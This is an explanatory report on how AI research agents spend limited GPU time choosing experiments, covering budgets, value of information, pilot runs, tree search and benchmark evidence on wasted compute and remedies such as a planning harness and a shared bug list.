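# How well AI research agents choose experiments when compute is limited

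## What does it take to choose experiments well on a limited compute budget?

A research agent is a language model that runs experiments in a loop and decides for itself what to run next. Most of the experiments are in machine learning, such as training a small model with a new optimizer or comparing several ways of filtering a dataset. A program called the scaffold gives the model tools, memory, instructions and often a search procedure. On each pass through the loop, the agent proposes an idea, writes the code, runs it on a graphics processor (GPU) and reads the result.

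Choosing the next experiment is a separate skill from coding. An agent can implement every experiment without a bug and still pick ones that yield no useful information. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) isolated this skill by giving six agents the same code editor and the same system for running experiments, so that they differed only in how they chose what to try next. People have also been slow to hand this choice over to agents. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use agents, people there still judge which ideas and results to pursue.

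### Three budgets

Every experiment draws on three budgets. Experimental compute is the processor time that runs use, measured in GPU-hours (one hour on one GPU). Wall-clock time is how long the work takes from start to finish. Tokens are the pieces of text that the model reads and writes as it plans, codes and interprets results.

Benchmarks limit different resources. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which compares models with human experts, an attempt ends after 40 hours of computation on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, or 120 hours of wall-clock time, whichever comes first. Tokens count toward neither limit. *PrimeScientist* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead caps tokens, at 1.5 million per task in its main experiments, and does not count GPU-hours or elapsed time. An agent that looks efficient under one of these rules may therefore be wasteful under the other. *EverMine*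 (2026), a study of agents that search for trading signals, limits six resources jointly but does not define how to convert one into another.

The same number of GPU-hours can give an agent more or fewer chances to learn from its results. With forty GPU-hours on a single GPU, an agent can run forty one-hour experiments in sequence and learn from each before choosing the next. It could run the same number in one hour on forty GPUs, but it would have to choose them all before seeing any results. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore limit each attempt to one GPU and one experiment at a time.

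Experimental compute is usually the first resource to run short because it costs the most. In one task from *ComputeWise*, by Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had to choose among nine optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. Its tokens cost about $2, while the GPU time it held cost about $520. When METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, set agents to speed up the training of a small language model, experiments made up around 70–90% of the cost of most attempts. METR thought its setup probably inflated that share, since the agents had constant access to four multi-GPU machines and little reason to limit their use. Over a ten-week project, the agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) used about 2,400 GPU-hours on some 150 jobs, and its longest single run took six days.

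There is also an economic argument that compute will become scarcer relative to everything else. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats AI research as a product of cognitive labour and research compute. If neither can easily replace the other, compute becomes the limit once labour is cheap. Researchers whom Forethought interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected much the same, though they thought that better experimental design, better priorities and earlier stopping could produce considerably more insight from the same hardware. Token costs still matter in some settings. By mid-August 2026, a researcher at the 90th percentile of agent use at OpenAI was using more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day. Where each experiment takes only minutes on a cheap machine, running the model can easily cost more than running the experiments.

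### What the agent has to decide

The agent's most visible decision is which candidate method or piece of code to test next. It also sets the scale of the run (model size, amount of data and number of training steps) and the number of seeds. A seed fixes a run's random choices, and the same code scores somewhat differently with a new seed, so repeating runs with different seeds makes a comparison more trustworthy but multiplies the compute it needs. In *Designing Informative Actions* (2026), a benchmark that scores proposed experiments by information gained per unit of budget, a design with six interventions and nine seeds uses 7.75 of the 8 available units, which leaves too little for another experiment of that size.

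An agent can stop a run before it finishes. In the optimizer task, half an hour of training was enough to tell that eight of the nine candidates could not pass the stated test. Finishing those eight runs was "unneeded work", Pakhomov and colleagues' term for runs whose results the question does not require.

Deciding when to abandon an approach is harder, because a bad score has several possible causes. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (Juneja, Jain and colleagues, 2026) lists a wrong hypothesis, faulty code and too little training time among them. In its example, an untuned Transformer, the network design behind current language models, scores below an older design called an LSTM. An agent that follows scores alone will keep improving the LSTM, though the Transformer might overtake it after tuning. Finally, the agent has to decide when to stop and give its answer, which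 may be well before the budget runs out.

All of these decisions draw on the same compute budget. *Beyond a Better Score* (2026), which covers agents that build models of physics data, describes how a run that uses more compute than expected leaves less for the candidates planned for the next round. Some environments make this trade-off explicit. In *RSIGym* (2026), each service call uses part of a budget that the agent can check at any time, so the agent must decide how to divide it between generating data, training candidates and evaluating them as part of the research problem.

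### Exploration, exploitation and the value of a run

Exploration means trying candidates the agent knows little about, while exploitation means refining what already works. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (2026) describes an agent for advertising models that interleaves the two. It tests ideas separately, then combines the most promising ones and refines them further.

The right mixture depends on how much budget remains, because a discovery can only help the runs that come after it. A discovery on the last run is useful only if it is itself the answer. Yu and colleagues' agent accounts for this when it chooses which of several open branches of research to continue. It raises each branch's average score to a power and picks a branch with probability proportional to the result. The power is the total budget divided by the remaining budget, capped at 10. If two branches score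 0.6 and 0.4, the better one has a 60% chance of being picked at the start (power 1), 69% when half the budget remains (power 2), and 98% when a tenth remains (power 10).

This rule averaged 0.598 across eight tasks, compared with 0.563 for always taking the best branch, 0.551 for a standard exploration formula and 0.546 for picking at random. Each average comes from a single search per task, and random picking did better on two tasks, so the ranking is suggestive at most.

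Statisticians distinguish two versions of the problem, which *Efficient and Generalizable Tuning Strategies for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2021) explains. In the first, every trial counts, as it does for a doctor whose patients all need to get well, and the aim is the highest total reward. In the second, only the final choice counts. A research agent usually faces the second version. Its failed experiments use up compute but do no other harm, so exploration has less of a downside than everyday intuition suggests.

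Cheaper, but not free, and the usual way to price it is the value of information. *Value of Information* (2026) applies the idea to agents that must decide whether to ask their user a question, and the arithmetic carries over to experiments:

value of a run = expected value of the best choice after seeing the result − expected value of the best choice now − cost of the run

The middle term is what the agent could get by acting at once. The term before it is what the agent could get after seeing the result, averaged over the results that might come back. If every possible result would lead to the same next step, the two terms cancel and the run's value is minus the compute it uses. *CrashGym* (2026), a test of agents that experiment on simulated market crashes, states the principle: "The value of an experiment is the decision it changes." Kanke (2026) argues in *rTaste* that an agent that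 proposes experiments with predictable outcomes wastes a limited budget even if it runs each one correctly.

By the same calculation, an agent should stop when no available run has a positive value. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) gives an example in which a model must choose one of 14 options, and each inspection of an option lowers its score. Before special training, the model found the leading option early but inspected all 14 anyway, which took 134 off its score and left it at −40.71. After training, it chose the same option but stopped after eight inspections, which took off only 27 and left it at 66.29.

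### When a pilot pays

A pilot experiment is a small run that helps decide whether a full run is worth the compute. Suppose that one of ten ideas is good, that a full run takes 20 GPU-hours and reliably shows whether an idea works, and that the budget is 100 GPU-hours. The budget covers full runs of five ideas, so picking five at random gives a 50% chance of finding the good one.

Now give each idea a 2-hour pilot. The ten pilots cost 20 GPU-hours and leave 80, enough for four full runs on the ideas that did best. The agent succeeds if the good idea is among those four. If the pilots carry no information, that happens 40% of the time and the agent has made its position worse. They pay only if they place the good idea in the top four more than half the time. Longer pilots should rank the ideas better, but they also shorten the list of ideas that can get a full run:

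| Length of each pilot | Cost of ten pilots | Full runs left | Success if pilots carry no information | Success needed to beat no pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pilots | 0 GPU-hours | 5 | 50% | n/a |
| 2 hours | 20 GPU-hours | 4 | 40% | over 50% |
| 4 hours | 40 GPU-hours | 3 | 30% | over 50% |
| 6 hours | 60 GPU-hours | 2 | 20% | over 50% |

The best length for a pilot depends on how fast its accuracy rises with more time. In *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), an agent ran cut-down versions of candidates with less data, fewer validation splits and shorter training. It selected correctly 78.5% of the time with five minutes, 82.8% with thirty minutes and 84.0% with four hours. Going from five minutes to four hours took 48 times as long and raised accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. If these results are typical, short pilots are the better use of limited compute.

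### How tree-search agents work

In many agents, a fixed procedure in the scaffold makes part of the choice of experiments. The most common procedure keeps a search tree, a record of attempted solutions in which each new attempt modifies an earlier one. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) describes how one such agent, AIDE, works on data-science competitions.

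AIDE first has the model write several solutions from scratch to get independent starting points. Each draft consists of a short plan and a complete script that trains and evaluates a solution. If a script crashes, AIDE gives the model the error message and prompts it for a repair. To improve a working script, AIDE prompts the model for exactly one measurable change, such as a new feature or a different training schedule. The prompts include a running summary of earlier designs and scores. After the initial drafts, AIDE improves whichever working script has the highest validation score, which the agent can see while it works. When time or the allowance of attempts runs out, the agent submits the script with the best validation score. A hidden test score then measures how well it did.

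Always building on the current best is a greedy rule, and it can abandon a branch after one unlucky result. Monte Carlo tree search is the usual alternative. It walks down from the root and at each fork takes the branch with the largest value of

average score of the branch + c × √(log of visits to the parent ÷ visits to the branch)

The square-root term gives an option a bonus that grows while the search explores other options and shrinks each time the search returns to it. The constant c sets how much the agent explores, and setting it to zero removes the bonus. *MARS* (2026), a more recent agent, runs this kind of search over the same drafting, debugging and improving steps.

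### Simple rules as a yardstick

An agent's choices can only be judged against an alternative, and two automatic rules are useful for this comparison. The first is random search, which picks candidates at random without using earlier results. The five full runs in the pilot example were a random search.

*Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) describes successive halving, a rule that stops weak runs early. It divides the budget equally among rounds. Each round spreads compute evenly over the remaining candidates and then drops the worst half, until one is left. With ten ideas and 100 GPU-hours, there are four rounds of 25 GPU-hours. Each idea first gets 2.5 hours. The best five get another 5 hours each, and the best two of those get another 12.5, which brings both to the full 20. That takes 75 GPU-hours and leaves enough to repeat one of the two with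 a new seed. The rule requires runs that can resume where they stopped and early results that predict late ones, since it would drop a slow starter like the untuned Transformer in the first round.

Rules of this sort are hard to beat. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compared language-model agents with established tuning algorithms at equal compute, on settings such as the learning rate of a small language model. The algorithms consistently did better when both searched the same fixed set of options. Letting the agents rewrite the training code narrowed the gap but did not close it. The strongest models tested were Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Stronger models have since been released, so the result supports continuing to compare agents with these algorithms more than it shows what agents can do now.

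### Why a final score is not enough

Most benchmarks report how good an agent's final solution was. Better choices raise that number, but so do other things.

Coding skill and infrastructure are among the things needed to choose experiments well on a limited compute budget. When Toledo and colleagues rebuilt AIDE in their own software environment, using the same underlying model, the share of attempts that won a competition medal rose from 35.2% to 45.9%. Replacing AIDE's greedy rule with Monte Carlo tree search, while leaving its drafting and improving steps unchanged, made only a marginal difference.

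Choosing experiments well also takes prior knowledge. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) traced a language model's apparent skill at tuning to the sensible default configuration it started from. The model's own proposals added at most 0.4 percentage points to the score it was optimising, and nothing measurable on held-out data. What an agent knows can also reverse the effect of a larger budget. On one astronomy task in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents with no extra information about the task fell from −0.43 to −0.71 with more budget (zero is no better than guessing the average), probably because they pursued a wrong approach further. Agents with a partial description improved from −0.61 to −0.38.

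Luck also affects an agent's results. On a continual-learning task, the strongest of the six agents that Zou and colleagues tested averaged an improvement of 0.349 over three repeats, with a standard deviation of 0.339. Across all 18 tasks, that agent, an elaborate tree search, scored 0.193, while a simple hill-climber, which keeps a change if the score rises and discards it otherwise, scored 0.192. The hill-climber made its gains early and the tree search made them late, so the choice between them would have mattered much more with less compute.

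Jaffe and Sherburn deal with the coding problem by having one separate model write the code for every participant. They measure research taste as compute efficiency, meaning how much compute a model needs to reach an expert's score. Final scores relative to the experts doubled about every 14.6 months between 2023 and 2026, while compute efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

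## How much of the GPU time that agents use does the answer need?

Pakhomov and colleagues measured how much of an agent's computing was unnecessary, which a final score does not show. They built tasks whose right answers they knew in advance and timed how long agents took to reach them. Across nine tasks, eight models from leading AI companies used 52% of their GPU time for work that the answer required and 22% for work it did not. The GPUs were idle for the remaining 26%.

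### A simulated GPU and nine tasks

One attempt at a ComputeWise task can hold four GPUs for most of a day, so running hundreds of attempts on real hardware would be very expensive. The benchmark instead replays runs that other researchers recorded. The agent writes and launches its scripts as usual, and the imports and data loading run on an ordinary processor. When a script reaches its GPU work, a modified version of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, looks for a matching recording. It then waits as long as the original run took and returns the original losses and scores, which the agent can use to decide what to do next.

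Pakhomov and colleagues repeated 194 of the jobs on real GPUs. All 14 decisions that depended on training speed came out the same as in the recordings. Evaluation scores were less reproducible, and the correct answer to one task changed under a newer version of PyTorch.

The agent keeps its GPUs until it answers, so an idle hour costs as much as a busy one. The measure is therefore a ratio of times:

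time ratio = agent's time to a correct and supported answer ÷ a careful schedule's time on the same task

A ratio of 2 means that the agent took twice as long as the careful schedule. The assumption behind the measure does not always hold. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) describes agents that return idle GPUs to a shared pool and request new ones when they have something to run. Idle periods should waste much less GPU time in that setup, but unneeded work still wastes just as much.

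Each task consists of a short brief, scripts, data and four simulated H100 GPUs (eight in one task). Four tasks draw on evaluations of different ways to compress the key-value (KV) cache, the memory in which a language model stores intermediate results for text it has already processed. The other five replay training runs.

In three tasks, the agent must fill in a results table, so every job is necessary and only the order matters. In the other six, the brief states a decision rule, and early results can make later jobs unnecessary. The last column of the table shows how the agents split their GPU time when they had no help.

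| Task | GPU-hours on offer | GPU-hours required | Careful schedule | Required / unneeded / idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KV results table, jobs listed in the brief | 36.1 | 36.1 | 9.1 hours | 71 / 1 / 28% |
| KV results table, jobs not listed | 36.1 | 36.1 | 9.1 hours | 71 / 2 / 28% |
| Results table on eight GPUs | 53.3 | 53.3 | 8.1 hours | 53 / 1 / 46% |
| Which KV methods stay within 2 points of the uncompressed model? | 36.1 | 9.0 | 4.7 hours | 23 / 38 / 39% |
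| Which of five optimizer setups to adopt? (version A) | 27.8 | 20.8 | 5.6 hours | 66 / 20 / 15% |
| The same question on other runs (version B) | as A | as A | 5.6 hours | 67 / 20 / 13% |
| Which of three optimizers is best, at 95% confidence? | 31.6 | 15.3 | 4.1 hours | 42 / 40 / 17% |
| Which of seven data filters is best? | 10.8 | 6.2 | 1.6 hours | 70 / 0 / 30% |
| Which of nine optimizers to adopt? | 70.6 | 15.4 | 4.0 hours | 22 / 69 / 9% |

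The 52% describes tasks chosen because agents do badly on them, not a sample of ordinary research, so agents may waste far less elsewhere. Pakhomov and colleagues drafted 28 realistic requests, each built on a guess about how agents lose time, and most of the guesses were wrong. In one draft, five pieces of training had to run one after another, and the brief listed them after 36 independent runs, but agents still started the chain within a minute in all four attempts. The team dropped twelve drafts because agents wasted too little time on them. They kept a task only if at least two of three models typically took 1.25 times as long as the careful schedule and the waste remained after two simple remedies.

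### Nine optimizers, fifty runs

The task with the most unneeded work is choosing among nine optimizers. A candidate passes if its loss after 1,000 training steps is at least 0.005 lower than the baseline's and its training takes no more than 25% longer. The files list fifty training runs of 68 to 142 minutes each, five for each candidate and five for the baseline.

An agent could rule out eight of the nine candidates from a line in the training log that appears 3 to 26 minutes into each one's first run. If it stopped each of those runs as soon as the line appeared, it would need only ten full runs, presumably five of the baseline and five of the remaining candidate. The careful schedule does this in 4.0 hours.

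Claude Opus 5.5 ran all fifty runs to the end. It gave the right answer after 19.0 hours, a time ratio of 4.8, and its GPUs were busy for 93% of that time. Dropping the unneeded runs would have saved more than 13 hours. Removing all idle time would have saved less than an hour and a half, because the fifty runs need 70.6 GPU-hours, which is at least 17.7 hours on four GPUs.

Opus was typical. Nine of twelve attempts by various models completed all fifty runs, and together the twelve spent 68% of their GPU time on candidates that their own results had already ruled out. GPT-6 Astra's fastest attempt kept its GPUs 98% busy and took 18.1 hours.

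The careful schedule has an unfair advantage because it is built with advance knowledge of which candidate will pass. Without that knowledge, the ratios would be about 9% lower. The instruction in the files to do five runs per optimizer doesn't fully explain the GPU time agents used. According to the paper's calculation, an agent could start all five runs of every candidate, stop each at its deciding log line and still finish in 6.5 hours.

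### Why busy GPUs can mislead

Utilisation, the share of time GPUs are busy, is the usual measure of how well someone uses them, but unneeded work also raises it. A GPU is just as busy when it trains a rejected optimizer as when it trains the winner. The 19-hour attempt had excellent utilisation. Of the 24 attempts that kept their GPUs at least 90% busy, 16 took at least 1.25 times as long as the careful schedule.

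GPU use can mean either the time that jobs hold the GPUs or the time that the GPUs spend computing. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents eight GPUs each for 104 hours to improve a small language model. Jobs held the GPUs for 93% of the available hours, but device readings showed the GPUs computing for only about 75%. Part of the gap came from job startup and from reinforcement learning, where each training step had to wait for the longest answer in its batch. GPUs sat idle waiting for their agents for less than 1% of the GPU time, because the agents could run several experiments at once and each result woke the agent that had requested it.

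None of the three figures shows whether the experiments were worth running. The team's best score reached about 60 after $2,400, and the last six points cost about $8,000 more. ComputeWise can label a run as unneeded because each brief contains a rule that settles the question. The agents in Zhou and colleagues' project were only trying to raise a score as far as possible, so there is no comparable rule for telling which runs were necessary.

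Other agents do leave hardware idle. In *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026), coding agents had eight H200 GPUs and twelve hours to improve published scientific models. The GPUs were often idle, and the agents ran some experiments one after another when they could have run them in parallel. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), where coding agents train real robots, no agent kept its GPU busy throughout the research time. The agents stopped to read logs, write code and debug, and sometimes failed to start training runs that could have shared the GPU.

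Ordinary processors show the same pattern. In *AOS-Bench* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents managed a stream of computing tasks on a four-core machine. Median use of the cores stayed below 30% under every way of organising the work, even while tasks waited. Always running two tasks at a time came within four percentage points of the best success rate agents achieved by scheduling the tasks themselves.

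GPU utilisation can also be low on clusters run by people. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) monitored a shared GPU cluster for ten days and found that the GPUs averaged 29% of their computing capacity, while the median multi-GPU job waited two days in the queue. Human-run clusters also do work that adds little. Pakhomov and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis by Jeon and colleagues of a production cluster, where successful jobs used an average of 62% of their GPU time after their training loss was already within 0.1% of its lowest value.

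### Where the time goes

The median time ratio across the benchmark was 1.44. Of the 125 attempts that produced a correct and supported answer, 32 took at least twice as long as the careful schedule, and nine of those took more than four times as long.

Agents were good at fitting jobs onto GPUs. Only 5% of all GPU time passed with a GPU idle while a job was ready to run. On the six decision tasks, agents took a median of 1.05 times as long to finish the jobs they launched as the best possible schedule for those jobs would have taken. Their median time ratio on these tasks was 1.46. The two figures measure time to different end points, so they can't be subtracted, but the contrast suggests that agents lose more time by launching the wrong jobs than by scheduling them badly.

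Most of the idle time on the results tables comes from starting one long evaluation too late. It lasts 8.1 hours, and the whole set of forty comes to 9.0 hours per GPU, so it has to start almost immediately. The brief lists it 36th, agents tended to work down the list, and the median attempt started it 3.4 hours in. It then could not finish before hour 11.5, long after the other GPUs had run out of work.

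It is less clear how much the agents are to blame for this, because no file states how long the evaluations take. A short trial of each would have shown their order by length and used almost no GPU time, but this works so well partly because the simulator runs every example at the same speed. If the comparison schedule had ordered jobs by the size of their workload instead of by their true length, half of the Claude models' median ratios on the two forty-job tables would have fallen below 1.25.

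Small jobs that share a GPU also slow down more in the simulator than on real hardware. When Pakhomov and colleagues corrected for this on the table without a job list, Opus's median fell from 1.41 to 1.23 and Astra's from 1.29 to 1.14.

The evidence for unneeded work is firmer because it doesn't depend on guessing how long a job will take. Agents did unneeded work on the nine-optimizer task, and also when they had to decide which compression methods stay close to the uncompressed model. The method tested in the 8.1-hour evaluation fails a different evaluation that takes 22 minutes, so an agent that runs the short one first never needs the long one. On the task that required 95% confidence, 22% of GPU time went to repeats run after the comparison was settled. Another 18% went to extra repeats of one optimizer while the others still had too few.

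Two of the smaller optimizer tasks are more debatable. In these tasks, one setup fails on speed six minutes into its first run, yet agents finished all three of its runs in 30 of 38 attempts. The briefs call for "each setup's mean", which an agent could reasonably read as including the rejected setup. When one of the two tasks was worded more clearly, three models still had median ratios between 1.29 and 1.43, on two attempts each. A researcher might also want the extra results for another purpose.

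Even when an agent chooses the right jobs, it can lose time between them. On the data-filtering task, three attempts by Opus trained the same 16 models and reached the right answer, but the fastest took 1.74 hours and the slowest took 3.68. In the slowest attempt, Opus prepared the data with one processor task per filter to keep the documents in their original order. The GPUs were then idle for two hours between two batches of training.

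### Simple remedies

A one-sentence instruction can prevent most of the simplest kind of waste, which is leaving GPUs idle while jobs wait. In an earlier version of the benchmark, agents received a plain list of jobs and had to run all of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 divided fourteen short jobs among four GPUs in advance, so three GPUs sat idle while jobs still waited for the fourth. In all eight attempts, it took 1.45 times as long as the best schedule. Adding a sentence that asked it to keep every GPU busy while work remained reduced this ratio to 1.02, and a job scheduler, a program that starts the next job whenever a GPU becomes free, reduced it to 1.08.

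On the nine research tasks, neither remedy worked. Pakhomov and colleagues tested both with Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5:

| Share of GPU time | No help | Told to keep GPUs busy | Given a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle while a job was ready | 5.9% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Idle with nothing to launch | 22.4% | 22.3% | 21.5% |
| Unneeded work | 21.3% | 26.3% | 24.6% |
| Required work (the remainder) | 50.4% | 50.9% | 51.3% |

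Both remedies reduced the idle time they targeted, but the agents filled that time with unneeded work. The instruction was to keep the GPUs busy "until all the runs are finished", which encourages agents to launch every available run. In the nine-optimizer task, three of six unaided attempts by these two models launched fewer than fifty runs. With either remedy, all twelve attempts launched 49 or 50. The agents still didn't start the long evaluation early, because neither remedy included information about which job was long.

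Telling agents to finish the work as fast as possible did not help much either. Eight of the 14 attempts yielded a time ratio, with a median of 1.43. The sample includes only tasks on which waste persisted after the first two remedies, so these results show how the remedies fail but give little indication of how often they would be enough.

Reminding an agent to use its hardware more efficiently can also lower the quality of the result. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, tested such reminders on data-science competitions, where an agent had one GPU and twelve hours. The agent received a reminder whenever CPU or GPU use fell below 50%, but at most once every five minutes. Over 14 competitions, it beat an average of 51.1% of the human entries with the reminders and 58.8% without them, a difference of 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence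 interval 1.7 to 13.9).

Both groups in that comparison also received scheduled messages about how much time had passed. In a separate 24-hour test on 29 competitions, these messages alone lowered the average from 69.3% to 63.9%. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that unexpected messages may distract the agent. They did not report how the agent's GPU use changed, so the agent could also have shifted towards unneeded work.

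Tools for running several jobs at once also haven't clearly improved results. Brilliantov and colleagues found no significant difference when they removed such tools, and in *ResearchGym* (2026) adding one made results worse.

More detailed guidance has done better. Zhong and colleagues gave agents written instructions to monitor running jobs, prioritize the more ambitious experiments and avoid jobs that compete for the same processor. They also gave them guidance on generating ideas and an hourly checklist. With this package, Claude Opus 4.6's average improvement over the published models rose from 10.4% to 20.1%, and that of OpenAI's coding agent Codex rose from 4.4% to 8.1%. Because the agents received all three parts together, the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from better use of the GPUs.

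Some systems don't leave all the management of GPU time to the research agent. In *AlphaLab* (2026), an ordinary program gives each free GPU to the next experiment in the queue. This keeps the hardware busy but does not check whether the next experiment is still worth running. *LLMZero* (2026) addresses this with a separate language model, which compares each training run with the best completed one every 15 minutes and decides whether to stop it. It stopped 62.1% of runs early and saved an estimated 40–60% of the GPU time needed to finish them all. The stopped runs were never finished, so it is unknown how many would have overtaken the best completed run.

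### Planning before the first run

Pakhomov and colleagues combined these two approaches in what they call a harness, a set of instructions for the agent plus a program that handles the jobs. The work proceeds in four steps:

1. Before anything runs, the agent writes a plan. It quotes the decision rule from the brief, names the candidates and lists every job that the rule could require, with a guess at how long each will take.
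2. The agent marks some jobs as checks. A check is the cheapest result that could rule a candidate out, and the candidate's other jobs wait until it has passed. If a figure partway through a run could settle the matter, the plan names the log line to watch.
3. The program starts the jobs. It gives priority to whatever heads the longest chain of remaining work, and it corrects the agent's guesses about length as the logs come in.
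4. When a result could decide something, the program wakes an agent and shows it the candidate's figure next to the one it has to match. The agent gives a verdict. If it rejects the candidate, the program stops that candidate's running jobs and removes the rest from the queue.

For example, in one attempt at the KV compression question, Sonnet chose two short evaluations as the checks for each method. About thirty minutes in, one method scored 59.96 points against 62.42 for the uncompressed model, exceeding the permitted gap of 2 points. An agent rejected it seven seconds later, and the program stopped one evaluation and removed two more from the queue, including the 8.1-hour one. Five other methods failed in the same way, and the six rejections eliminated 21 of the 36 planned evaluations. Sonnet answered after 4.5 hours, compared with 9.7 hours in an unaided attempt in which it launched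 all forty evaluations.

Pakhomov and colleagues measured excess time by taking each model's median time ratio on each task and adding up the amounts above 1. For three Claude models, the harness cut this total from 23.3 to 2.5, or by about 90%. A version for Codex cut the excess by 63% for GPT-6 Astra and 48% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Across all five models, the total fell by 82%.

These percentages probably make the harness look better than it is. It was adjusted on the same nine tasks, and on five of them it ran on a later version of the simulator than most of the unaided attempts did. Nearly all of the unaided medians for the Claude models come from only two or three attempts. The tasks were also selected for their long unaided times, so some of those times might have fallen on a second try even without the harness. Still, attempts that ran every available job and attempts that stopped early differ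 by hours, which is hard to attribute to chance.

With the Claude models, a typical attempt using the harness cost $0.17 to $14.89 in tokens. For all but one pairing of Claude model and task, it saved 1.2 to 57 GPU-hours, worth $8 to $394. With Astra, the tokens cost $17.61 to $182.62, so the harness would have to save a lot of GPU time to cover that cost.

Instructions without the program were enough for some tasks. In an earlier version, agents carried out a similar plan by hand. On an optimizer task where the only saving was one early rejection, Haiku and Sonnet did as well this way as they later did with the program. Code seems better suited to keeping four GPUs supplied with jobs for nine hours, as the forty-job results table required. On that task, Haiku took 1.27 times as long as the careful schedule by hand and Sonnet took 1.13 times as long, compared with 1.00 for both with the program.

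### Where the plan falls short

The harness can only stop a job if the plan provides for stopping it. On the task that required 95% confidence, the agent had to decide how many of the 49 training runs to use. The careful schedule checked the results at three preset points and stopped at the second, after 24 runs. Of 48 plans by Claude models, 27 included such intermediate checks, and their attempts took between 0.64 and 1.30 times as long as the careful schedule. Seventeen attempts ran all 49, and those with a valid answer took more than twice as long as the careful schedule. Opus included intermediate checks in 15 of 16 plans, and Haiku never did.

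Nine of the plans that used every run called for one analysis at the end. A single analysis is statistically sound, because repeated looks at the data raise the chance of a false positive unless the test corrects for them. But these plans have no earlier stopping point, and the program could add one only by redesigning the experiment.

The other weakness was judging which job would be long. On the eight-GPU results table, every plan underestimated the 8.1-hour evaluation relative to its other jobs, by a factor of 1.4 to 12, so the program started it late in 45 of 47 attempts. Even when Pakhomov and colleagues recalculated the schedules with the job's true length in each plan, the program started it immediately in only 21 of the 47. The program predicted lengths partly from the times of other methods on the same workload, which were shorter and lowered its estimate for the slow method.

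All of this evidence concerns single-GPU jobs that existed before the agent started. The agent chose from a fixed list, so a plan could name every job in advance. Pakhomov and colleagues have not tested the harness on research where the agent invents its next experiment from the results of the last one. An agent working that way can waste compute in ways that a fixed list mostly prevents, such as running into the same bug again in a new branch of a search tree.

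## Do agents repeat themselves or search too narrowly?

An agent that invents its own experiments can waste compute by trying something that has already failed, or by making small changes to one approach while better ones go untested. Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, looked for both problems in two tree-search agents, AIDE and ML-Master. They found three main kinds of waste: the agents repeatedly ran into the same bugs, ended their searches without tuning their models, and kept exploring unproductive branches.

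The agents worked on nine data-science competitions with tabular data. Each agent made ten attempts per competition, and each attempt had two hours on 22 CPU cores. Au and colleagues used only GPT-5-mini, a small model, to save money, so some of the mistakes may be rarer with stronger models.

### The same bug in every branch

Each node in AIDE's search tree is a candidate solution. When a script crashes, AIDE shows the error message only to the model call that tries to repair it. The model writes the other branches without seeing that message and often makes the same mistake there. In AIDE's runs, 46.0% of nodes had a bug that had already appeared in the same attempt. Since 45.3% of nodes failed, nearly every failure seems to have been a repeat.

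In one attempt at a rainfall-prediction task, AIDE's first script used an option that the installed version of a machine-learning library no longer accepted. AIDE generated nearly the same code 72 more times, and only 2 of its 74 nodes worked.

Au and colleagues address this with a "debug consultant" that keeps one list of bugs for the whole tree. It briefly records each crash and adds the fix once a node finds one that works. Every later prompt includes the forbidden patterns and the known fixes. The consultant also closes a branch if its script times out or leaves an empty log. With the consultant, 31 of 39 nodes worked on the rainfall task, and AIDE had time to combine three models. Its test score rose from 0.875 to 0.952, where 1 is perfect.

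| AIDE, 90 attempts | Without the shared list | With the shared list |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes that met an already known bug | 46.0% | 7.8% |
| Nodes that ran without error | 54.7% | 79.0% |
| Bugs fixed on the first try | 41.4% | 72.4% |
| Attempts with no valid result | 17 | 0 |
| Attempts that reached the top 10% of human entries | 22 | 38 |

For ML-Master, the number of attempts in the top 10% rose from 18 to 29. Each agent gained ten of its extra successes in a single competition where it had previously had none. In the other competitions, average scores among valid attempts changed by about 0.03 at most. The list seems to have helped most where one bug had blocked an agent almost completely.

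### What a crash costs

The 46% is a share of nodes, and the share of computing time was probably smaller. Au and colleagues note that working scripts took much longer than failing ones because they had to process the data and train a model, but they don't report the total time spent on each. Failures would account for about 8% of the time if a failed script took a tenth as long as a working one, and about 30% if it took half as long.

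The share of trials that fail can be much larger than the share of the budget they use. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, random search lost 56% of its trials because the settings it drew needed more memory than was available. Each crash took less than 30 seconds, while a working trial trained for five minutes, so the crashes used at most about 11% of the 24-hour budget.

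A crash can still waste hours if nobody notices it. *Agon* (2026), which describes an autonomous research system, gives the example of a job that fails after five seconds while the system waits five hours before checking. Faulty code that keeps running can waste even more. Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, describe a bug at Amazon that sent 70 million text encodings to a single GPU for more than ten hours, although the job had several.

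### Trying failed ideas again

The Amazon agents used autoresearch, a short program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that follows a simple form of hill-climbing. The agent can edit the training script but not the evaluator. It makes a change, trains a small language model for five minutes on one GPU and keeps the change only if the validation score improves. If the script crashes, the agent tries to fix it a limited number of times.

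The loop keeps only one current version and starts each new experiment from it, so it discards any change that would have improved results only after further work.

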